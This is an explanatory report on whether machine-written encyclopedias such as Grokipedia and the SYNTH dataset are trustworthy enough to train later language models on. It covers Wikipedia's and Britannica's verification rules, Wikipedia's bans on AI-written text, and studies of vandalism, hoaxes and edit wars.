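# What makes machine-written reference works trustworthy enough to train future models on

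## Reference works as training data

A reference work, such as an encyclopedia or a dictionary, is a text that people consult for facts and trust without checking. For most of the history of encyclopedias, only people wrote and read them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now learn some facts from encyclopedias, and since 2025 they have also been writing them. Later models can learn from what earlier ones write, so it matters how good that writing is and what happens to the mistakes in it.

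This report refers to five works throughout. Wikipedia, launched in 2001 and run by the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation, is an encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Encyclopaedia Britannica is the traditional alternative, written by credentialed experts under a central editorial office. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes how xAI's language model Grok writes and revises its articles, while readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit. LLMpedia is a research encyclopedia whose articles a language model wrote from memory. SYNTH is a training set that the company Pleias generated from Wikipedia passages, and it was not meant for human readers. The last three are machine-written, meaning that a language model chose the facts and wording, whether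 or not a person reviews the result.

### From web page to model

Training data is the text a language model learns from. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After trillions of adjustments, the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, style and fact. The procedure works the same way whether the text is true or false.

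Developers select the text before training, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes that selection in unusual detail. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the readable text from each page's code, then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, unusually short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact and near copies reduced them to 9.7 billion. One classifier sorted these into 24 topics, another gave each document a quality score, and the team used both to decide how much of each kind to include. With academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedic text added, the final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens.

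Each of those filters is a verifier, a person, program or model that accepts or rejects text before its use in training. None of them checks a claim, a single factual statement that someone could look up on its own. The quality score comes closest, but it measures how closely a document resembles sample texts that the team chose as good, so a wrong date in a well-written paragraph doesn't lower the score.

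### Why developers value encyclopedias

If the filters cannot tell true from false, one remedy is to start from text that somebody else has already checked. OpenAI gave such text extra weight when it trained GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, lists English Wikipedia at 3 billion tokens out of roughly 500 billion available. Sampling by size would have made Wikipedia about 0.6% of training, but OpenAI gave it 3%. As a result, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered web text. OpenAI sampled more often from the datasets it viewed as higher in quality and accepted a little overfitting (learning the text too literally) in exchange. It also filtered the web text by similarity to a set of high-quality reference corpora.

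That figure is historical and should not stand in for current practice. Later reports are often vaguer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, divides its training mix by type of content, with about half of the tokens under "general knowledge", so outsiders cannot work out Wikipedia's share. *Olmo 3* does report that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 2.51 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the mix. That is also about their share of the pool the team drew from, so they got no extra weight in this stage of training. The Olmo team said that valuable but small sources may make little difference at this scale and are better kept for a later stage.

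The 0.04% figure understates Wikipedia's influence, because developers now also expand encyclopedic text into much more text before training on it. SYNTH is the clearest example. According to *It's All Training* (2026), Pleias started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia's volunteers keep of the most important subjects. Models then turned the passages into questions, answers and worked reasoning, producing almost 80 billion tokens. The stated reason for starting with an encyclopedia was control, since whoever picks the articles picks the facts that the trained model will memorize. Pleias also presents grounding, which means writing each passage from an identified source text instead of from the model's memory, as a protection against invented facts.

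Other developers already use SYNTH. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model that another team trained on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH, roughly three times the size Pleias gives for the whole set. The team then trained it on about 4 million more synthetic documents written to imitate SYNTH. So machine-written text derived from an encyclopedia is in ordinary use as training data.

The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch training set, accepts synthetic text made from traceable sources, such as translations or sentences generated from a database. It excludes text that a model produced on request about some topic, and gives encyclopedic paragraphs as an example, because the source of the facts may be untraceable. The objection is to missing provenance, the record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and how it has changed. An encyclopedia written from a model's memory,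 as LLMpedia was, would be excluded however accurate it was.

### Who may use them, and on what terms

Wikimedia has argued strongly that Wikipedia improves the quality of AI answers. In a November 2025 post, quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, the foundation wrote that when developers try to leave Wikipedia out, the answers become "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". Wikimedia has a financial interest in this claim because it sells fast access to Wikipedia, and the quoted passage includes no experimental evidence. GPT-3's training mix shows that a leading developer shared Wikimedia's opinion, but not that the opinion is correct.

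The companies have been willing to pay. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers alongside Google, Pleias and others. Customers can get single articles, an hourly updated file of a whole language edition, or a live stream of changes. heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots* reports that heavy users pay fees and must cite the source, and that Wikimedia charges no royalties for the content itself.

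In March 2026, Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had used nearly 100,000 of their articles as training data without permission, according to The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS reported that OpenAI responded that its models learn from publicly available data and that this is fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed copying.

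Wikimedia's legal position falls between the two. On October 29, 2026, it asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the main copyright case against OpenAI. Wikimedia argues that training on copied text is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. The judge approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on November 6 but had not yet ruled on fair use when Hendrix (2026) described the case a few days later in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

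Wikimedia's concern with credit bears on accuracy as well as money. In the post that Techdirt quotes, Wikimedia argues that people who never visit Wikipedia are unlikely to become volunteers who add to it. Fewer visitors also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. The foundation had put the fall in human traffic at 8%, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

### Reading an article and training on it

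A person who reads a Wikipedia article has several ways to avoid being misled. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check material against a published reliable source, so a doubtful date should have a footnote. A banner may warn that the article lacks sources or that its neutrality is disputed. The article's talk page, where editors argue about its content, may show that the date is contested, and the article's history shows whether editors have repeatedly undone each other's changes. A reader who returns a month later may also find that the mistake has been corrected.

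Training data usually keeps an article's statements but not the material that accompanies them. Text preparation commonly strips out footnotes and banners, and the talk page and edit history are separate pages that may never enter the dataset. Even when a footnote survives, the model learns it as more text to predict and does not open the source to check the statement against it.

Chatbots can also use an article in a third way, called retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web, copies passages into the model's input and builds the answer from them. It can link to the article, and it picks up a correction as soon as it fetches the corrected page. Techdirt recounts that the Guardian found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia. That finding was evidence about the sources behind ChatGPT's answers, but it did not show that OpenAI had trained a model on Grokipedia.

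Suppose a fictional Harrow Bridge opened in 1878, and an editor adding the date to Wikipedia types 1887 by accident. The footnote cites a county history that has the right year. Three weeks later a reader checks the footnote and corrects the date, which fixes the problem for Wikipedia's readers.

In the second of those three weeks, however, a developer took a snapshot of the encyclopedia, a copy that later corrections do not reach. The extraction software keeps the sentence "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1887" and drops the footnote. The sentence passes the filters because it is clean English prose on a respectable subject. Removing duplicates may help or hurt. The Olmo team kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near copies, so if another website had copied the faulty article and the crawler reached that site last, the faulty version would be kept instead of the corrected one.

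The model is then trained to predict "1887" after "The Harrow Bridge opened in". One occurrence may not be enough for the model to memorize the year, particularly if other documents give 1878, and models often fail to memorize obscure facts at all. But a developer who gives encyclopedias extra weight repeats the sentence several times, and Pleias amplified every seed passage a hundredfold. If one of those passages had included the sentence about the bridge, the pipeline could have produced dozens of differently worded exercises with the wrong year, all faithful to their source. *It's All Training* cites earlier research which found that good rewriting helps a model memorize better than plain repetition does, and there is no reason to expect this to be true only of accurate statements.

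Months later, somebody asks a chatbot when the bridge opened, and it answers 1887 in the same tone as everything else it says. If the user puts that date into a new article, or the model writes one itself, the date is back in a reference work and can enter the next snapshot. Alex Lum, a longtime Wikipedia administrator, described this risk to Information Age after the English edition's volunteers voted 40 to 2 in 2026 to prohibit the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) quotes the New York Times reporter Tiffany Hsu, who wrote that chatbots repeat Wikipedia "often imperfectly, polluting the information ecosystem that feeds into the encyclopedia".

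### Rewriting the corpus

Elon Musk has proposed running this loop on purpose to remove errors. In June 2025 he wrote on X that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (quoted in Business Today's *Too much garbage*, 2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, which includes a screenshot, reports that xAI would then retrain Grok on the rewritten version. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data take in "far too much garbage". He also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

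The complaint has some merit, since the filters described above do let falsehoods through. But in this plan Grok both writes the text and, unless xAI adds an outside check, verifies it. If the model has learned the wrong date for the Harrow Bridge, 1887, and then processes a document with the correct one, 1878, it may well "delete the error" by replacing the correct date with the wrong one. The retrained model would then have less data to contradict the mistake. More generally, repeatedly training models on model output can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety.

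Grokipedia appeared four months after Musk's post and may be the first step in the plan. Public evidence does not establish whether xAI has trained Grok on it. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that xAI has not disclosed the composition of Grok's training data.

### Two questions about trustworthiness

Arguments about whether an encyclopedia is good enough to train on often conflate two questions that need different evidence. One is whether the text is accurate now. To find out, an auditor breaks articles into claims and looks for evidence on each. The true rate is the share of all checked claims that the evidence supports. Unverifiable claims, which the evidence consulted neither supports nor contradicts, lower the true rate even though they may be correct. If an auditor checks 100 claims and finds support for 80, contradiction for 5 and nothing either way for 15, the true rate is 80%, although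 only 5 claims have turned out to be wrong.

Trustworthiness also depends on whether people can find and fix errors, which the share of true statements doesn't measure. It matters whether claims cite sources that readers can check, whether anyone is looking for errors, how long a false statement lasts before someone corrects it, and whether the correction reaches the copies that developers use. Edit histories and correction logs are the best places to find this evidence.

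How accurate a reference work is doesn't determine how easily its mistakes can be fixed. A carefully edited printed encyclopedia may be very accurate, but the mistakes in copies already printed can't be fixed. A wiki may have more mistakes, but its editors may fix most of them within days. Someone looking up one date today will care mostly about the true error rate. A developer who plans to train successive models on successive versions of the same work has as much reason to care about repair, because an error that nobody can find will remain in the next version, and by then the models that learned it may be helping to write the articles.

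## The rules by which Wikipedia and Britannica check their text

Most checking on Wikipedia takes place after publication, because on most pages a change becomes public as soon as someone saves it. Volunteers wrote the rules for this checking and can rewrite them. No editor-in-chief approves articles, and administrators, who are volunteers who can block accounts, lock pages and delete articles, have no special authority over an article's content. Britannica does most of its checking before publication, with paid staff.

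### What a new sentence has to satisfy

Suppose an editor adds "It was the first steel bridge in the county" to the article on the fictional Harrow Bridge. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for this sentence, as for everything else in an article. The policy also requires a footnote for quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must support the sentence directly, so a book that mentions the bridge's steel girders but doesn't compare the bridge with others isn't enough.

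On Wikipedia, the burden of proof lies with whoever adds a sentence or restores one that was removed. The rule matters because an editor can invent a fact in seconds that may take a day in a library to disprove. If doubters had to disprove such claims, one careless editor could keep a dozen others busy. Under this rule, they only have to point out the missing footnote.

Even an editor who grew up beside the bridge and is right about it needs a published source, a rule the policy once expressed as "verifiability, not truth". Editors are often anonymous and can't examine one another's knowledge, but they can look in the same book. But an article may faithfully repeat a mistake in its source. Checking the footnote exposed the mistyped opening date of 1887 only because the county history had the right year. If the book had misprinted the year, the footnote would have made the error look well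 supported.

Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should look for sources whose publishers are independent of the subject and have a reputation for checking facts. These include academic journals, university textbooks and established newspapers. Blogs, personal websites and social media mostly don't count as reliable, although a recognized expert's own site may. A surprising claim needs several good sources.

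Wikipedia's rules don't allow its articles to cite Wikipedia, sites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. Without this rule, a newspaper could repeat a mistake from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia could then cite the newspaper as support for it. Chatbots make the rule harder to apply, since a journalist who gets a date from a chatbot may not know that it came from Wikipedia.

An editor can footnote every fact and still reach a conclusion that nobody has published. For example, one book might describe the Harrow Bridge as steel and date it to 1878, while another lists the county's other steel bridges, all of them later. The editor infers that the Harrow Bridge was the county's first steel bridge. Wikipedia's rule against original research forbids this, because neither book makes the claim and the second book's list may be incomplete. The inference may well be correct, but editors can't include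 it until someone else publishes it.

The last of the core policies, neutral point of view, applies when sources disagree. Articles should represent each significant view roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, attribute disputed statements to the people who make them, and usually leave out views that almost nobody holds. Neutrality therefore depends on which sources editors consider reliable. If they decide that a group of newspapers is unreliable, articles no longer need to include opinions found mainly in those newspapers.

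### The path of a disputed sentence

A second editor who doubts that the Harrow Bridge was first can add a tag, which prints "citation needed" after the sentence and leaves it in place. Other tags mark a footnote that nobody has checked, or one whose source was found not to support the text. The editor can also delete the sentence at once. For most material, the policy leaves the choice to the editor's judgment, but editors must immediately remove contentious and poorly sourced statements about living people. In a 2006 email that the policy still quotes, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told editors to remove unsourced rumors "aggressively" instead of tagging them.

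Wikipedia editors have never fully agreed on when to delete unsourced sentences. On the verifiability policy's talk page, in *Verifiability/Archive 77*, one editor complained that a colleague deleted plausible sentences because they had been tagged for too long, without first looking for a source. The complainant conceded that a strict reading of the policy allowed the deletions, but found them unhelpful. The disagreement affects training data too, because unsupported sentences left in an article may lose their tags on the way to a dataset, while deleting such sentences also removes some true ones.

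According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, the burden of proof falls on a sentence's author only when an editor expresses a concern that the information is wrong, unverifiable or original research. Objections to its tone or level of detail don't count.

Say the second editor deletes the sentence, and the first restores it with a footnote to the county tourist board's website. To remove it again, the second editor must give a specific reason. Two good reasons are that tourist boards tend to overuse superlatives and that a history of engineering describes the girders as wrought iron. The editors then continue the argument on the talk page.

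If the two can't settle it there, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, take the website to a noticeboard where editors discuss sources, or open a request for comment. This is a public invitation to discuss a stated question, and it usually stays open for about a month. An uninvolved editor, called the closer, then reads the discussion and records the outcome. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, closers should judge the strength of arguments by existing policy, and should consider the headcount but not let it decide the outcome. Editors disapprovingly call it a "supervote" when a closer imposes a personal view. In this case the closer would probably find agreement to drop the sentence, or to report the tourist board's claim beside the engineering history's description.

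Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and later became one of its harshest critics, objects to this procedure. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger (2026) argues that closers pick a winning view when they should look for a compromise or a fair account of the competing views. Closers do have power, because somebody has to decide which arguments rest on policy, and people who read only the article never see the arguments that lost. But a plain vote would let any organized group override the engineering history. The discussion also stays public, so other editors can read it and contest the closure. Sanger's evidence in this passage is the wording of the advice, which doesn't show how fairly closers behave in practice.

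### Which sources editors trust

Wikipedia editors argue about some sources so often that they keep a summary of the results, called the perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*). They created it as an index to past discussions, and it isn't a policy. Its main categories range from sources that editors generally trust to sources that the software blocks them from linking to. Researchers have used the list to score the sources that Grokipedia cites. The examples below come from the list and from Wikipedia's article about it, *Perennial sources list*.

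| Category | What editors may use the source for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Most facts within its area of expertise | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus, or marginally reliable | Depends on the case | Newsweek since 2013 |
| Generally unreliable | Exceptional cases only, and never information about living people | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | Almost nothing except uncontroversial descriptions of itself | ANNA News |
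| Blacklisted | Nothing, unless a specific link has an exemption | Natural News |

Deprecation is a strong warning, but Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explains that an editor can still save a citation to a deprecated source. A filter may show a warning, and if the editor dismisses it, the filter marks the edit for others to see. Blacklisting stops the edit altogether, and administrators mostly use it against spam, not simply to mark the least accurate sources.

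A source can have different ratings for different subjects. Wikipedia editors couldn't agree on whether Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency, is reliable for general reporting, but they rated it generally unreliable on controversial topics and international politics. A program that gives each publisher a single score misses these differences.

Editors add sources to the list, or move them within it, through discussion. In September 2021, for example, an editor opened a request for comment about the news site NewsBlaze on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 353*, 2021). Participants chose among four standard options: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, or deprecated. The editor reported that articles used the site 348 times. One of the first people to reply supported deprecation, saying Wikipedia shouldn't be using NewsBlaze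 for anything.

Editors can reopen a rating if a publisher changes or new evidence appears, although reopening a recently settled dispute may count as disruption. A rating can also depend on procedure, as it did for the Ukrainian broadcaster 112 Ukraine. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation, including 112 Ukraine, which was also blacklisted. A year later someone noticed that the discussion had never mentioned the broadcaster by name. Editors then discussed it properly, agreed only that it was generally unreliable, and reversed the blacklisting.

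The list is a limited measure of quality. Two significant discussions are normally enough for an entry, and a discussion can count as significant with only two or three participants. After four years without a new significant discussion, the entry gets a label warning that opinion may have changed. Absence from the list doesn't show whether a source is good or bad, because a journal may be so obviously good that no one has argued about it.

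### Reverts, blocks and bots

While this discussion goes on, either editor could keep changing the article back. The three-revert rule in Wikipedia's edit warring policy limits each person to three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Undoing part of an edit counts, and so does undoing something different each time. Several uninterrupted edits by one person count as a single revert, and reverts from a second account count toward the same limit. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up will usually count as edit warring too.

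Editors who exceed Wikipedia's limit on reverts have broken the rule even if they were right about the content, so an administrator can stop an edit war without knowing anything about the subject. The limit doesn't apply in urgent cases, including the removal of obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations and poorly sourced contentious material about living people. Administrators can lower the limit to one revert on especially disputed subjects.

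An editor who breaks the rule for the first time usually gets a 24-hour block. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage, so an administrator shouldn't impose one to punish somebody for a quarrel that is already over. Administrators must give a reason for each block, must not block their opponents in a content dispute, and must accept review by others. The blocked editor can appeal.

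An administrator can also protect the page, so that only more established accounts or only administrators can edit it for a time. This stops the fight but leaves one side's version on display, and that version may be wrong. Editors joke about this in an essay titled "The Wrong Version".

Programs block or undo much of the crudest damage. ClueBot NG, which volunteers run, uses machine learning to estimate whether a new edit is vandalism and reverts edits it scores as very likely vandalism. Edit filters check for patterns when someone tries to save a page, and can warn the editor or refuse the change. Tools such as Huggle and Twinkle help people review recent edits and undo bad ones quickly, though their users shouldn't undo good-faith changes without an explanation. These programs are good at recognizing insults and blanked pages, but a change from 1878 to 1887 looks like thousands of legitimate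 corrections, and it usually takes a person with the source to notice the error.

### Britannica's named experts and paid staff

At Britannica, editors, fact-checkers and copy editors would work on the sentence about the Harrow Bridge before it went online. The company commissions many of its major articles from specialists and prints their names. Staff write and revise much of the rest under a collective byline, "The Editors of Encyclopaedia Britannica". A reader who doubts a statement can send a comment or suggest a change, but the staff decide whether to make it.

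Britannica's online articles have a history page that lists dated changes, with a brief description of each and the names of the people responsible. These names indicate expertise better than Wikipedia's pseudonyms do. But the page doesn't include every earlier version of the article or the discussion between author and fact-checker. Britannica articles also have far fewer footnotes than Wikipedia's, so readers have a harder time checking the facts themselves.

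The two encyclopedias therefore depend on different people to correct mistakes. If Britannica's expert makes a mistake and the staff miss it, a reader has to report it and an editor has to have the time and willingness to fix it. The company's reputation gives it a reason to do so. On Wikipedia, someone has to notice the mistake and care enough to change it, but they don't need the author's permission. Hundreds of people might do this for a popular article, but perhaps nobody would for the one on the Harrow Bridge.

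A copy of Wikipedia made for training data will contain some sentences that an editor added a minute earlier and nobody else has read. Britannica's process should catch more errors before a copy is made, but any that get through may stay until its small staff returns to the article.

### Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

Both systems assume that writing takes some effort. Language models changed this for Wikipedia, because one person can now produce articles much faster than volunteers can check the footnotes. In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete machine-written articles without the usual discussion when the articles show strong signs that nobody reviewed the output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor said that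 quickly generated bogus content is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly.

A broader but very short guideline followed on November 24, 2025. Under it, as quoted by Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline didn't cover rewriting existing articles.

In a vote that ended on February 15, 2026, German Wikipedia's community prohibited text created or edited with a language model, both in articles and on discussion pages. The result was 208 to 108, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). Editors may still use a model to correct spelling and grammar, to help with research, or to translate from another language edition if they check the whole translation. Repeat offenders risk a permanent block.

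On March 20, English Wikipedia replaced its short guideline with a ban on using AI to generate or rewrite articles. Maiberg's report for 404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, describes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use the suggestions after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles into English if they know the source language well enough to check the result.

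Maiberg gave the count as 40 to 2, which Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* and others repeated, while some news reports gave 44 to 2. The difference matters little to the outcome, since closers don't decide by headcount and support was overwhelming either way. That support came from a few dozen people, however, compared with 316 voters in Germany. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

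The stated reason for the English rule is that text from language models often violates the core content policies. Lebleu, the editor who proposed it, also stressed how much work such text creates. In early March, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu said in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Administrators could already block unapproved bots without warning, but that power didn't cover people who pasted in a chatbot's text themselves. Lebleu told Maiberg that an earlier attempt to expand the guideline had failed before editors' mood shifted toward "genuine worry".

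Wales gave a similar reason in June, separately from the vote. He told the news agency AFP that newer models invent facts less often but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He did not give an error rate to support this judgment.

Opponents in Germany mainly argued that nobody could enforce the ban. They said no detection method provides good enough evidence, and they expected endless arguments about who had used a model. Some thought Wikipedia was cutting itself off from tools that students already use. Others wanted a two-thirds majority for such a large change, which would have taken 211 votes, three more than the ban received. Some supporters also thought that applying the ban to discussion pages was excessive.

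The Slop News' *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports that an English opponent of the rule argued that it rewards lying about AI use. The Slop News describes itself as an AI newsroom, so its article is weak evidence of what the editor wrote, but the argument is a good one. If editors had to disclose their use of a model, developers could use that record to filter training data. Editors who would lose an article by disclosing it have a reason to keep quiet, and the text then looks human-written. The ban may reduce machine-written text on Wikipedia while making what remains harder to find.

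The English and German Wikipedia communities both tried to limit false accusations. Quartz reports that under the English rule, style alone doesn't justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like language models. German administrators are supposed to block someone only on very clear evidence. A false accusation can drive away a volunteer, and Wikipedia depends on volunteers to check its text.

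Checking citations is a better test than running an AI detector, because a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence is a problem whoever wrote it. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* how its staff spot-checked new editors' work, concentrating on whether the citations were real. It takes longer, and someone still has to check that the real sources support the text.

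Seven months after the English vote, Lebleu was still discussing changing detection methods and unreliable citations in an interview for IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). The rule permits machine translation with human review, so it doesn't guarantee the "purely human-written corpus" that the headline describes as its aim, and a developer can't treat everything added after March 2026 as human-written. Maiberg had previously reported on editors whose machine translations introduced errors into articles.

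The existence of these rules doesn't prove that anyone followed them. Wikipedia's verifiability policy links to a backlog of articles that still need citations, and its edit-warring policy includes a reminder that nothing detects violations automatically. Britannica employs fact-checkers, but that doesn't establish how thoroughly they checked a particular article. To find out whether editors followed the rules for the sentence about the Harrow Bridge, a reader has to look at the edits or open the source.

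## What edit histories show about how Wikipedia corrects itself

Wikipedia keeps almost every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account or internet address that made it. Talk pages have histories too, and anyone can download both. Researchers have used them to study how quickly editors undo bad edits, how long hoax articles last, and which editors fight with each other.

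Edit histories don't show which version of a fact is right, so researchers rely on indirect signs of error, such as edits that other editors undid or articles they deleted. This method misses any error that nobody noticed.

### Vandalism with and without ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG, the program that reverts likely vandalism on Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated the outages as natural experiments, because they removed the program without a researcher having to do so. Wikipedia's rules and volunteers were much the same just before an outage as during it, so the program's absence is the most likely cause of any sudden change in how vandalism was repaired.

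The time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. Reviewers at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually caught up. Geiger divides Wikipedia's reviewers into bots, people working with semi-automated tools (whom he calls "cyborgs") and people working unaided. When the bot stopped, the other two groups took over its work and did it more slowly.

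The delay made little difference to a reader a year later. It matters more to someone taking a snapshot, because the number of bad edits visible at any moment is roughly the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they last. If vandals make 100 bad edits an hour and each lasts half an hour on average, a snapshot will contain about 50 of them. If the average rises to an hour, the snapshot will contain about 100, even if editors later remove every one.

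### How long hoaxes last

Hoax articles, which describe invented people, places or events, are a harder test than insults because they can look like ordinary articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 of them from English Wikipedia in *Disinformation on the Web*. In each case a user created the article, a trusted volunteer checked it in a routine called patrol, someone flagged it as a possible hoax during patrol or later, and editors discussed and deleted it. Volunteers patrolled 80% of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day.

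Kumar and colleagues measured how long hoaxes lasted between being patrolled and being flagged. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour, but only 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. This pattern would be expected if most checking happens when an article is new and later discovery depends on a reader who happens to be suspicious.

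Among 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got three views a day, only slightly fewer than genuine articles of the same age. But 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each. An article on an invented "Bicholim conflict" held Wikipedia's "good article" award for five years before editors exposed it in 2012. "Jar'Edo Wens", supposedly an Aboriginal Australian god, appeared in at least one nonfiction book before the hoax was discovered in 2015.

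The researchers compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with hoaxes that patrollers caught, genuine articles, and genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged. The successful hoaxes had a median length of 134 words, against 71 for genuine articles. They also had far more links, fact boxes and footnotes than the hoaxes that failed. Wrongly flagged articles tended to lack these features, so editors seem to have judged partly by appearance, which led them both to miss hoaxes and to flag genuine articles.

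The better clues to a hoax lay outside the article. Other Wikipedia pages already mentioned the subjects of about 60% of genuine articles when those articles were created, compared with 40% for successful hoaxes. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the first mention was less than an hour old when the article appeared, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who hadn't logged in wrote 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, and the researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers preparing for their articles. A quarter of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of genuine articles.

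The researchers also showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. People were right 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the traits above scored 86% on the same pairs, but it also had the creator's editing record and the mentions in other articles, which the people didn't have. In their summary, also titled *Disinformation on the Web*, the researchers report that a classifier trained on appearance alone did no better than chance.

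Fluent prose and correct formatting are now weak evidence that an article is real, because a language model can easily produce both. Better clues, such as the age of the account that created the article, are missing from a dataset that keeps only the article's text. Waiting a week before copying new articles would keep out most of the hoaxes that editors eventually catch, but the remaining hoaxes would be the hardest to distinguish from real articles.

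These survival figures probably understate the problem somewhat, because they exclude hoaxes that nobody has discovered. The study also leaves out false statements inside genuine articles, such as a wrong date for a real bridge. Wikipedia had no way to tag a single invented fact in an otherwise correct article, so the researchers had no practical way to collect these statements.

### Measuring edit wars

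Unlike vandals and hoaxers, who know that their text is false, each side in an edit war may sincerely believe that it is correcting the other's mistake. Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars, because popular articles attract vandals, whose changes other editors constantly revert. The article *Benjamin Franklin*, for example, has a long list of reverts but no serious dispute.

*Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011) introduced a better measure of conflict, which Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues applied to the English edition in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012). It relies on mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's work. To find reverts, software turns every version of an article into a short code and looks for repeats. If version 12 has the same code as version 9, the person who saved version 12 has reverted the person who saved version 10.

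The controversy score is then

*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

For each pair of editors who have reverted each other, *N*ᵈ and *N*ʳ are the two editors' edit counts on the article. The formula takes the smaller count from each pair, adds these up over all the pairs except the one with the highest value, and multiplies the total by *E*, the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. Taking the smaller count gives vandals little weight, since they rarely make many edits before an administrator blocks them. Leaving out the top pair excludes private feuds between two people.

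Suppose four editors have been fighting over whether the Harrow Bridge was the county's first steel bridge. Ana has made 40 edits to the article, Ben 25, Cem 10 and Dot 2.

| Pair who reverted each other | Smaller number of edits | Counts toward the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 25 | No, highest pair |
| Ana and Cem | 10 | Yes |
| Ben and Dot | 2 | Yes |

The sum is 12 and four editors were involved, so *M* is 12 × 4 = 48. If only Ana and Ben had been fighting, *M* would have been zero, however long they continued.

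Yasseri and colleagues compared scores with human judgments and set the threshold for a controversial article at 1,000. In January 2010, about 12,000 of English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles (roughly 0.4%) exceeded it. When the researchers excluded very short articles and those with fewer than 100 edits, the share rose to about 5%, so the overall figure understates conflict where people were actively editing. Fewer than 100 articles scored above a million.

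Because the score almost never falls, a flat stretch means that editors have stopped fighting. In many controversial articles, the score climbed steeply and then leveled off, which the researchers classed as consensus. A smaller number of articles went through repeated edit wars with calm periods between them. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, the wars were about 1,300 edits apart, perhaps because new editors arrived who disliked the earlier settlement. In the remaining articles the dispute never settled, and all the articles with the highest scores were in this group.

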